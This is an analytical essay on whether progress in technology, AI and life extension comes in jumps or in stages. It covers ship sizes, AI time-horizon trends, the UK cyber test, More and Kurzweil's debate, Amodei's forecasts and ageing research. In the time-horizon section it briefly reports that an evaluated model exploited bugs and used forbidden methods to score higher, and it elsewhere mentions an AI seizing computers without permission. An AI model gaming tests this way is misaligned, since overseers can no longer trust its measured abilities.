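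People often compare AI with nuclear technology. Grace notes that they usually have in mind a reactor going critical, as in Yudkowsky's example. A reactor can go critical whether or not nuclear bombs are far more powerful than TNT, so the jump in explosive power is not evidence that AI will behave like a reactor.

The Great Eastern, which Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed and which went to sea at the end of the 1850s, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. The researchers had no long series for the largest ships of all kinds, so in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) they compare it with the Royal Navy's biggest battleships. If warships grew exponentially, the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead in tonnage. But a hyperbola fits the warships better:

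tonnage = 1/(*c* × year + *d*)^(1/3)

Here *c* and *d* are constants fitted to the data, and the bracket shrinks to zero in about 1869, when tonnage becomes infinite. On this curve the Great Eastern was only 11 years early. It could hardly have been earlier, because the curve reaches every tonnage by 1869.

No ship exceeded the Great Eastern's length until 1899, its gross tonnage until 1901 or its passenger capacity until 1913. It was built to carry passengers to the Far East, but there were never enough of them, and its owners lost money. It was more useful for laying telegraph cable, including the second transatlantic one. The history of ship size is a rare record of a real trend approaching the date at which its formula reached infinity. One builder went far beyond what customers would pay for, and the record then stood for forty years. A single ship is weak evidence about other hyperbolas,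 but it shows that a very large jump need not start a period of faster progress.

Other jumps often coincided with a change in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for a superconductor rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump suggests that more fast progress may follow.

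### How the measure changes the answer

The first transatlantic cable put the speed of a 140-character message 2,085 years ahead of its trend. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts tracked the total capacity of transatlantic cables from 1956 and found that it grew smoothly.

Nuclear weapons did not clearly improve explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, a ton of TNT cost about $10,000 in 1920, while the same explosive power from an additional early atomic bomb cost nearly $17,000. The TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb, so the true gap was smaller. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a general reason such measures might change smoothly: when people care a lot about something, they search hard for improvements and find many small ones.

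The group's other results fit this explanation fairly well. The 16 measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, and the other 22 measures had 0.7. If AI is similar, we should expect more jumps on narrow tests than in its overall usefulness. But the difference may instead be due to the researchers finding it easier to get data on features.

Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, looked for jumps independently. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* examined the fastest journeys round the world and measured each jump by both the time saved and the proportion saved. The table shows these results alongside two of AI Impacts' cases.

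| Event | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Round the world by liner and train, 1870 | 740 years (days saved) | 1,986 years (proportion saved) |
| Round the world by plane, 1931 | 11 years (days saved) | 40.5 years (proportion saved) |
| Round the world by spacecraft, 1961 | 1 year (hours saved) | 27.5 years (proportion saved) |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | 416 years (exponential) | 11 years (hyperbola) |
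| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 7,000 years (power per weight) | no clear gain (power per dollar) |

Yuri Gagarin's orbit is hardly a jump if we extend the earlier records in a straight line, but that line would eventually have predicted journey times below zero, so proportions are the better choice here. For the Great Eastern, we can choose between the two curves only by judging how trends normally behave.

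A big jump on one measure may also matter very little beyond that measure. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. Printing mattered enormously, but AI Impacts found no robust jump from it. The growth rate changed more clearly, as the number of books produced had been doubling every 104 years and began to double every 43.

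### Fifty technologies from a list

Sempere later tried to estimate how common jumps are among technologies that hadn't been chosen for having them. He took fifty from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read about each one and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous: yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. Twelve of the fifty, or 24%, seemed to have had big jumps. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and so put the chance that a technology ever has a large robust jump at about 10%, compared with 32% in AI Impacts' sample.

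This sample is fairer, but the judgements are less reliable. Sempere relied mostly on encyclopedia articles, and admitted that someone interested in discontinuities would probably see too many of them. Readers also pointed out that the fifty entries differ greatly in breadth. Robotics is a whole field, so it is likely to contain a jump somewhere, while condoms are a single product. AI is also a broad field, so a jump somewhere in it would not be surprising, or necessarily important.

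A more basic objection was that the idea of continuity is almost useless for thinking about AI. With enough hindsight, a historian can find some quantity that rose smoothly before almost any upheaval, even if only a few specialists were watching it at the time. European shipbuilders saw their ships improve gradually, but the Aztecs encountered them suddenly. This is a good reason to ask who experiences a change as sudden, but the measurements are still useful because people who watch a smooth trend can get warning of what is coming.

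For AI, Sempere raised the estimate to 30%, partly because the language model GPT-3 seemed like a possible jump. Critics replied that GPT-3 followed a trend its developers already knew, in which performance improves predictably with the size of the model and the amount of training. They thought any jump would have to come from spending. But even a secret trillion-dollar project, about 10,000 times as expensive as the largest of the day, would have been slightly less than four years ahead, because the computing power used for AI was growing so fast.

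### AI's time horizons

The same difficulty affects the best-known measure of AI progress. METR introduced the "50% time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person an hour. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon of the best models has doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, and every 89 days when measured from 2024.

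In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at 320 minutes. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend. But Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra acknowledged this in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

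By AI Impacts' method, this was a small jump. Going from 320 minutes to 12 hours takes 1.17 doublings, or 229 days at the long-run rate. It happened in 76 days, so the jump was five months. The doubling time since 2024 gives a jump of four weeks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and even 66 hours would have been a jump of less than two years.

A technology that grows as fast as AI can transform a profession without ever registering as a discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale, which measures how many years ahead of its trend a technology has jumped. At the long-run rate, the horizon doubles more than 18 times in ten years, which multiplies it by about 400,000. To count as ten years ahead, the successor to Opus 4.5 would have needed to manage tasks that take a person roughly a thousand working years. Ship sizes grew so slowly that one unusually large ship could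 be four centuries ahead.

The growth rate is therefore a better place to look for a break. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, with no very large jumps. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that in November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The trend has become steeper, though some of the change may come from the tests. When METR revised its tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which makes progress over the same period look faster.

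The same proportional increase in an AI model's time horizon can require a small or a large gain in ability, depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so steady improvement in ability could look like a leap in its time horizon.

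Cheating makes the newest figures even more doubtful. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs or used forbidden methods more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. Its horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

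A related measure shows a clearer jump. Researchers gave models tasks to solve without writing out their reasoning. From data up to April 2026, they predicted a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. If the true figure is 30, the model arrived at least three years ahead of the forecast. That is a large error for a forecast only months old, though it falls short of AI Impacts' ten years. The estimate is rough because the model scored close to the top of the test.

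### From never to always

The most abrupt AI result of 2026 came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Its hardest test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its completed runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

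Graded tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show a less abrupt change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, found that the average success rate on one set of long scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. On another set, success on the hard problems rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any problems in the top category. These gains are large for one generation of models, but far smaller than a change from never succeeding to always succeeding.

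A threshold can account for much of the difference. Suppose a task has 32 steps and one failure ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in 3% of attempts. At 99% per step it completes 72%, and at 99.9% it completes 97%. Real models can often retry a step, so the numbers are only an illustration. The record hardly changes until the technology reaches the threshold, and then it changes quickly, as it did with the range of early aeroplanes.

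AISI's previous test, a simulated 32-step attack, shows the early part of this pattern. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported at the time that it completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. A count of completed attacks would have stayed at zero until April, although models were already getting halfway.

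AISI built Zero Energy after April, so the test has no earlier trend, and nobody can say how many years early the December result was. The result did surprise the people best placed to predict it, who had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Partial scores can show that a threshold is getting closer, but forecasters can't predict when it will be reached without also knowing how far away it is.

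## Transhumanism in stages

Transhumanism has no single threshold like the one that made AISI's result look so abrupt. People could live much longer before they became any cleverer, or become cleverer first, and either change could reach some people long before others. Max More based his alternative to a sudden singularity on this possibility, and explained it in a 2002 exchange with Ray Kurzweil, who shared his aims but expected faster progress.

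### Three meanings of the singularity

When More and Kurzweil discussed what the word meant, More gave three definitions:

- A prediction wall: change becomes so fast and so deep that people now can say nothing useful about life after it. Some forecasters put the wall at a fixed date, often about 2035. Others accept a horizon that moves forward as people approach it.
- An AI singularity: superintelligence follows immediately from human-level AI and leaves people behind. More associated this version with Hans Moravec. In its happier forms, the machines raise people to their own level by uploading their minds.
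- A surge: people pass quickly, but not in one jump, into a condition without ageing, in which they are far more intelligent and can reshape their own bodies and emotions.

Max More expected the surge. He accepted that a single runaway AI was possible, but thought superintelligence was more likely to come by two of Vinge's other routes: a network of computers and their users, or a close link between person and machine. In both, people go through the change themselves.

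Max More had several reasons for expecting the change to come in stages. People can become posthuman at different times, so there may be no one date when humanity becomes posthuman, just as there was no one date when it learned to read. One person can also change in stages, and More thought it fairly likely that very long life would come before superintelligence. His third reason was that practice lags behind technology. Businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on American productivity became visible in the mid-1990s, after companies had reorganised their work. More advised companies on such changes and saw many projects to install customer-management software fail. The software usually worked, but the companies had not changed their procedures or staff incentives.

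Although More described the surge as gradual, he called it "an unprecedented break from the past" and expected the posthuman condition to be largely or completely incomprehensible to people as they are now. The surge would therefore be a break in kind, and perhaps in predictability, even if no measured quantity ever jumped. He expected it between 2020 and 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. By "gradual" he meant that the change would happen in stages, all of which could fit into one lifetime.

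Ten years later, according to *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), More still found the singularity "a little bit too 'singular'" because it seemed to require every technology to take off at the same pace. He added that a surge might level off, as an S-curve does.

### Why a superintelligence might have to wait

More had first argued for a surge in 1998, in an online discussion of Vinge's idea. He doubted that human-level AI would quickly produce anything much cleverer. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and their cognitive scientists haven't yet made anyone smarter. A machine that thought faster, he argued, would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. *Singularity Analysis*, a long reply to that discussion, treats the step from human-level to superhuman AI as a separate question.

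This part of More's case looks weaker now than the rest. He accepted that millions of fast artificial researchers working together would bring impressively rapid improvements, but he thought a few would make little difference. Companies can now run AI systems in very large numbers, and these systems already speed up the design of their successors.

More's other argument does not depend on how superintelligence arrives. Even if it appeared overnight, he wrote, its effects would be continuous, because it would need money, equipment and the cooperation of people and companies that move at their own speed. This is almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's view that smooth progress in a laboratory can cause a sudden change outside it. More's argument is strongest for a machine that has to bargain for these resources. A machine that could take over computers or factories without permission would be delayed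 much less, though it would still need time to build things.

### Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil did not object to the surge itself. He thought his trends implied at least a surge in the first half of the century, and that a surge was compatible with exponential growth, which can look infinite to someone who cannot keep up. Enhanced people could keep up with more, so changes that nobody could follow now might make sense to them when they happened. He worked out that his date and More's were perhaps only five years apart.

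They disagreed more about what could slow technology down. More and Kurzweil both thought it unlikely that a cultural revolt would stop technology altogether, but More expected local setbacks and general delay. Kurzweil replied that two world wars and the Cold War had not affected the fundamental trends at all, and that the Great Depression was only a small deviation from them. He compared legal and religious obstacles to stones in a stream that the water flows around, and said that Intel had not been slowed down by the farmers who still ploughed with oxen. He also argued that companies that could not adapt would lose out to those that could, and that people were adopting each new technology faster than the last.

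The example of the oxen shows why this is only a partial answer. Intel did not need those farmers to do anything, but a treatment for ageing needs volunteers, doctors, regulators and years of observation, so the slow parts of society can delay it directly. More had already granted that Kurzweil's curves might describe the invention of new technologies very well, but he doubted that they described "their full implementation and effects". The smooth growth of computing power through the Depression is not evidence about either.

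Kurzweil's strongest example was stem cells. Opponents of embryo research were then trying to restrict it, and he predicted that the controversy would push scientists to convert one kind of adult cell into another. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka did something close to this, turning ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells. Scientists had found a way around the controversy, but developing treatments from this work has taken far longer, as More would have expected.

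Max More had no formal model of the constraints on the transition and guessed that they might delay it by two years or by twenty. He also thought they might ease late in the process. Once people could understand and adjust their own emotions and organisations, practice would catch up with technology, so Kurzweil's equations might overstate early progress and understate the last stages. This is plausible, but it makes the surge hard to test, because a slow start would not be evidence for or against it.

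### More's view since 2025

More returned to the subject in two 2025 essays, *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* in June and *The Non-Singular Singularity* in August. The brakes are mostly familiar: businesses built around older tools, organisations with the wrong incentives, people who distrust what is new, and regulations that differ from country to country. In the second essay More asks whether we should expect an intelligence explosion once machines reach or pass the human level, and whether we can keep accelerating change while avoiding both an explosion and a prediction horizon. In 2002 he presented the surge mainly as a forecast, but the second question implies that people might have to bring it about.

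A reader of the August essay doubted that change was accelerating at all. American productivity rose by 110% between 1950 and 1985 (2.1% a year) but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020 (1.7% a year). The reader claimed that in any two neighbouring periods since 1950, productivity grew faster in the earlier one, but it grew faster in the ten years after 1995 than in the ten years before. Still, the figures show no long-run acceleration, and the latest yearly rise of 2.1% only matches the average for 1950 to 1985. A reply below the essay conceded that there was no sign yet of faster growth from AI, but pointed out that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend rather than a smooth exponential. If so, past growth neither refutes nor supports their forecast.

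Max More has also become more cautious about AI itself. In a conversation with the writer Giulio Prisco, he doubted that large language models would lead to superintelligence or soon solve a biological problem as complex as ageing, and he expected regulation and culture to slow adoption. Prisco says in *A conversation with Max More* that his own view has moved the opposite way. The theorems that AI proved in 2026 make More's doubt about superintelligence harder to maintain. They have much less bearing on his doubt about ageing, because proving a theorem doesn't require observing people as they age.

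### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a similar middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), though he starts by imagining "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. He rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. He also rejects the opposite view, that data and social obstacles limit progress so much that more intelligence would add very little.

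To find out what lies in between, Amodei suggests asking how much an extra unit of intelligence helps with a given task. More pilots are little use to an air force that has run out of planes, but he thinks more intelligence would still help biology a great deal. He estimates that major discoveries, usually new ways of measuring or altering living things, come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but nobody realized for another 25 years that it could be used to edit genes. Amodei therefore guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into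 5 to 10 years.

Suppose a line of research needs ten successive rounds, each of which now takes five years, partly for thinking and partly for waiting on cells, animals or patients. Suppose also that AI then makes the thinking a hundred times faster but does not shorten the waiting.

| Waiting in each five-year round | Ten rounds now | Ten rounds with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50 years | 5.5 years |
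| 1 year | 50 years | 10.4 years |
| 2 years | 50 years | 20.3 years |
| 3 years | 50 years | 30.2 years |

Thinking a thousand times faster would hardly change the last column. Amodei's tenfold speed-up is possible here only if waiting is less than a tenth of the time, or if AI also shortens the waiting. He expects AI to shorten it somewhat, for example through better animal and cell models for predicting what will happen in humans.

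The calculation also explains two of his claims that seem to conflict. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, yet open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten, which averages at least a century per year. Each round takes a minimum time however clever the researchers are, so the first year might produce little. But many lines of research could go through their rounds in parallel and finish together.

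Amodei's argument about CRISPR benefits from hindsight. We now know which overlooked fact was worth pursuing, but researchers in 1990 had thousands to choose from, and finding the right one might have taken many failed experiments. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* objects that biology lacks the high-quality datasets a superintelligence would need, and that Amodei says little about the tools for producing them. Amodei's AI could help fill the first gap, since it would design and direct experiments as well as analyse data, but producing new data would take more time. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), agrees with much of Amodei's essay but thinks that human failings, institutions and laws will slow progress more than Amodei expects.

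Clinical trials are the hardest case. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work and researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Drugs that work very well get through faster, as the mRNA vaccines for COVID did in nine months. But a vaccine trial can end once enough volunteers have caught the disease, while ageing takes decades. Amodei himself says that drugs against ageing will need a quicker way of testing. His argument is therefore more convincing for curing particular diseases than for the much longer lives that transhumanists want.

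Amodei returned to the same imagined country in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, this time to discuss its dangers. In 2024 he had expected AI to help build better AI, but thought the effect would be smaller than people might imagine. He now writes that this feedback loop is "gathering steam month by month" and may be only one or two years from the point where one generation of AI builds the next on its own. He kept his definition of powerful AI, including the remark that the physical world may limit its speed. So he still expects society to change more slowly than the machines do, but he worries more about the speed of both. One of the five risks he lists is that rapid change might be radically destabilising even if the AI is peaceful and nobody misuses it. Like Altman, Amodei has a commercial interest in such forecasts, though a long list of dangers serves that interest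 less obviously.

### Does the gradual forecast need the sudden one?

Amodei's ten years begin only when powerful AI exists, and many transhumanists now rely on AI in the same way. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues in *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira* that if we can make beneficial general intelligence soon, "we can cure aging and death and scarcity". Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that More, at an online debate in January 2026, stressed the risk of not using general AI, because ageing is killing everyone now alive and AI could help to prevent it. In 2002 he had expected long life to come before superintelligence, but if it can only come afterwards, the gradual forecast seems to depend on the sudden one.

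Modest aims, such as a somewhat better drug for heart disease, clearly do not require superintelligence. For larger aims, AI may affect when they are achieved more than whether they are possible. If Amodei is right that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of ordinary biological progress, then biologists without it could expect to make the same progress by some time between about 2076 and 2126. Someone who is 40 in 2026 would by then be between 90 and 140. Slower progress might therefore achieve these aims for humanity, but too late for almost every transhumanist now living. This may be why More recommends biostasis, his term for preserving people after death in the hope of later revival, as an emergency plan.

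The objection also depends on the assumption that needing very capable AI is the same as needing a singularity. Amodei's scenario includes very capable AI but no instant transformation. Specialised systems might also do some of the work. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize even though it can't do the range of work a general researcher does.

But a weaker version of the objection still holds. An AI that can do most of a biologist's work can probably do most of an AI researcher's work too, with fewer delays. The people who built it to cure ageing would also have built what an intelligence explosion requires. A compressed century of medicine without an explosion is possible only if the feedback loop in AI research is weak, or if people keep it in check while still using the AI for biology. Nobody has settled whether the loop is weak. Keeping it in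 check, which is roughly what More was asking about in 2025, needs political agreement as well as good engineering.

### When small steps add up

Another objection is that the changes could add up to a rupture even if they come one at a time and people find each of them acceptable. If every generation lived 10% longer than its parents, nobody would think their children belonged to a new species. But after 25 generations, a lifespan of 80 years would have become about 870, and it is hard to believe that marriage, inheritance or criminal sentences would mean what they do now.

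This counts against anyone who concludes that the whole change must be acceptable because every step was. People judge each step against what they are already used to, and nobody asks them about the total. It does not count against More, who says outright that the stages lead to a posthuman condition. Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) says that "the takeoff has started" and that so far it is "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Part of the reason may be that people adapt quickly. A simpler reason may be that most of life hasn't changed yet. Altman points out that robots do not yet walk the streets and that people still die of disease.

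Kurzweil would deny that the steps ever add up to a change in kind. He expected much the same future as More but wanted to call it "post biological" instead of "post human", because the new intelligence would come from human designs and, he hoped, keep human values. He also worried that talk of a "remaining human future" would make people think they were losing something. Descent alone does not settle whether there has been a change in kind, as the case of humans and apes showed. Whether the values last matters more than the name, and nobody can establish that in advance.

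One advantage of stages over a jump is that people can stop. If some people live to 120 and regret it, others can learn from their experience. This would be easier if, as More expects, people are at different stages at the same time, although the enhanced and the unenhanced would then have to share schools, jobs and elections. The advantage disappears if the stages are too short. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which also envisages a century of technological progress in a few years, warns that such a period would bring hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. If a treatment caused harm that took ten years to appear, doctors would discover it after ten years of further progress at today's pace, but at ten times that pace, a century's worth of changes would already have been built on the treatment.

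## How far transhumanist aims have been realised

If technology is going to meet transhumanist aims in stages, the early stages should already be visible. We can check this gradual forecast against the record for three aims: longer life, control over inherited traits and greater intelligence. For each, it matters whether a treatment restores a lost function or takes people beyond the human range. An implant that lets a deaf child hear provides an ability most people have, which has always been an aim of medicine. A treatment that let someone live to 150 would extend life beyond the longest human lifespan so far. Some treatments fall in between because they improve a healthy person's condition without exceeding the existing human range.

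### Longer life

Life expectancy in the leading countries has risen by almost 2.5 years per decade since around 1840, according to *Demographic Perspectives on the Rise of Longevity* (2020). No treatment aimed at ageing has come close to matching this total gain of about 45 years. Clean water, vaccines and antibiotics produced much of it by preventing early deaths. More people reached old age, but the maximum human lifespan hardly changed. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) notes that average life expectancy rose in long-lived countries between 1990 and 2019 while the maximum lifespan did not change. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at the age of 122, still has the longest documented lifespan.

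The rise in average life expectancy has also slowed. In 2024 the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues examined the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, together with Hong Kong and the United States. They defined radical life extension as a gain of 0.3 years per calendar year. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, a report on their paper, says that they found no developed country where this had happened since the late twentieth century. Their threshold is slightly higher than the historical pace of 0.25, so failing to reach it is weak evidence of a slowdown, but they also found that gains had clearly slowed since 1990. They estimated that, on average, girls born now in these places have a 5.1% chance of living to 100, and boys 1.8%.

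Olshansky, in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, attributes the slowdown to the ageing of the body. A cure for cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy, and a cure for heart disease about four and a half, because most people who escape one of these diseases at 80 soon face another.

Such figures usually combine the death rates of people of every age in one calendar year, so they don't follow any actual generation. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) follows people by year of birth in 23 rich countries and uses six methods to forecast the remaining deaths of those born between 1939 and 2000. Between the 1900 and 1938 cohorts, the highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. For the later cohorts, the forecast gain is between 0.22 and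 0.29 years. At the earlier pace, people born in 1980 would have lived to 100 on average, but in the forecasts no cohort reaches that average.

In Switzerland, 70% of the slowdown in progress is among people under 20, because so few of them now die that there is little left to gain. Falling death rates after 60 added 0.11 years per cohort in the earlier period and add 0.09 in the forecast. Progress against deaths in old age has hardly slowed, but it was never fast. The forecasts extend past trends, so they cannot account for a new kind of treatment.

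Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, offer some support to optimists. They compared 450 regions of Western Europe and found that the highest regional life expectancy kept rising by about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. They conclude that human life expectancy has not yet reached its limit. However, the average yearly gain in life expectancy across the regions fell from about 100 days for men and 72 for women in the 1990s to 55 and 35 days in 2018–19. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* likewise finds slower gains after 2011 in every country it covers except Norway.

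The steady record is slightly misleading because different regions hold it at different times, and those that led in the 1990s later slowed down. The western part of inner London rose from 132nd to first for men between 2005 and 2019, though part of that rise may be due to richer and healthier people moving in.

### Longevity escape velocity

Many transhumanists hope for longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy each calendar year. Remaining life expectancy would then no longer fall as people aged. They do not expect to reach great ages through gains of a few weeks a year.

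*Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) made an early case that successive therapies could keep extending healthy life without curing ageing all at once. Aubrey de Grey, a biogerontologist, supposes that a first generation of therapies repairs enough of the damage of ageing to lengthen healthy life by 30%. Recipients would gain about 20 more years, during which researchers could develop a second generation of therapies, and so on. Each generation would only have to arrive before the benefit of the last one ran out.

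De Grey also calculated how fast medicine would have to improve to achieve this. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine reduced the risk at every age by 10% a year, a person's risk would stay the same as they aged. The Gompertz model assumes that the risk of dying rises by a steady percentage with age, and *All-Cause Mortality and Life Expectancy by Birth Cohort Across US States* finds that it fits American deaths after the age of 35 well.

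Suppose a person of 60 has a 1% risk of dying within a year, and that death rates at every age fall at a rate *r*. After *t* years the person's yearly risk is

1% × e^((0.10 − *r*) × *t*)

The table gives the average number of years this person has left, if the same rate of progress continues for life.

| Yearly fall in death rates | Average years left at 60 |
|---|---|
| none | 20 |
| 1.4% | 22 |
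| 5% | 30 |
| 8% | 46 |
| 9% | 60 |
| 10% | 100 |

Above 10% the average becomes infinite. At 11%, the formula implies that 37% of people would never die, although in reality accidents would still kill people.

In the regions that Bonnet and colleagues studied, the risk of dying fell by between 0.7% and 2.4% a year in the 2010s, depending on age and sex. For people aged 75 to 84 it fell by 1.4% a year, which would give the person in the example about two extra years. Progress would have to be 4 to 14 times faster to reach escape velocity. The gains in life expectancy of 55 and 35 days lead to a similar conclusion, since they are 15% and 10% of a year. These figures overstate progress towards escape velocity because they measure life expectancy from birth and so include the prevention of early deaths.

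Escape velocity is therefore a threshold within a gradual programme. Increasing the yearly fall in death rates from zero to 5% adds ten years to the person's life, while increasing it from 5% to 10% adds another seventy. De Grey estimated that, with a sustained fall of 10% a year, the first person to live to 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. The average age at death would show little sign of this until medicine was close to the threshold, much as the record for crossing the Atlantic did not show the progress of early aeroplanes.

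The term "longevity escape velocity" is misleading in one respect, because a rocket that has reached escape velocity can turn off its engines, while people would need new therapies for as long as they wanted to live. De Grey expects research to be intense forever once the threshold has been passed. That would secure the money, but it would not guarantee that scientists always found the next therapy in time.

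De Grey and Olshansky disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think that treating diseases one at a time will never lengthen life much, and Olshansky accepts that science can modify ageing. Commenting on the 2024 paper, de Grey objected only that it called the necessary breakthroughs implausible without giving a reason. His objection is fair, because past death rates cannot show what a new treatment would do. However, no such treatment has yet had a visible effect on death rates in any population.

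### Making old cells young

Life Biosciences (2026), a Boston company, announced in January 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared a trial of ER-100, a gene therapy that might count as such a breakthrough, and by June the first person had received it. The therapy adapts Yamanaka's method, which relies on four genes. A cell that reverted fully to a stem cell would no longer work as a nerve or liver cell, so researchers try partial reprogramming, which aims to make the cell behave as if it were younger without losing its identity.

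Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, describes how the company does this in the eye. A virus carries three of the four genes into the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve, and the genes are active only while the patient takes a common antibiotic. In 2020, David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard and its collaborators used the same three genes to reverse vision loss in old mice. The main worry is that some cells could become cancerous. The eye is a sensible place to start because side effects there are less likely to be fatal than in many other organs.

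Three people with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, have had the lowest dose of the treatment. Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, reported in October that it appeared safe and that two of the three showed early signs of better vision. According to Life Biosciences' *Pipeline*, there were no serious side effects in the first 56 days, and the trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose. The two patients improved by more than 4 decibels in at least 28% of the points in their field of vision, so they could detect lights about two and a half times fainter there.

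This is good news about safety but weak evidence of benefit, since the trial had no comparison group and patients often do better in this kind of test with practice. Even complete success would restore sight without making anyone live longer. The company's chief scientific officer told Ledford that it was not attempting whole-body rejuvenation "at this point in time".

### Editing genes

Treatment of inherited disease has moved faster. In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby, KJ Muldoon, the first gene-editing treatment designed for a single patient. He was born with a fault in an enzyme the liver needs to dispose of ammonia, a waste product of protein that can damage the brain. Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, Kiran Musunuru and their colleagues took about six months to make a base editor for him. A base editor changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands, and a short piece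 of RNA guides it to the right place. After three infusions, KJ could eat more protein and needed less medicine.

The method matters more than the single case because researchers can treat a different mutation by keeping most of the same components and changing mainly the guide. In November 2025 the FDA's leaders proposed a way to approve such made-to-order treatments on evidence from only a few patients. If this works, gene editing could be used for thousands of rare diseases that no company would find it worthwhile to treat one by one.

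KJ's treatment gave him something close to a function that nearly everyone has. Editing a gene to lower cholesterol is a less clear case of restoring normal function. In early results from a Verve Therapeutics trial, also in 2025, a base editor that switches off a liver gene called PCSK9 reduced harmful cholesterol by 53% on average at the highest dose reported. The participants had heart disease or an inherited tendency to high cholesterol, but the same edit could in principle protect healthy people, an example of the movement from cure towards optimisation that Nikolas Rose describes. It would still not take them outside the human range, because some people are born with inactive copies of this gene. Scientists identified PCSK9 as a target by studying these people.

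These edits affect only the patient, whereas changes to embryos would pass to later generations. The one well-known attempt to edit embryos was by He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

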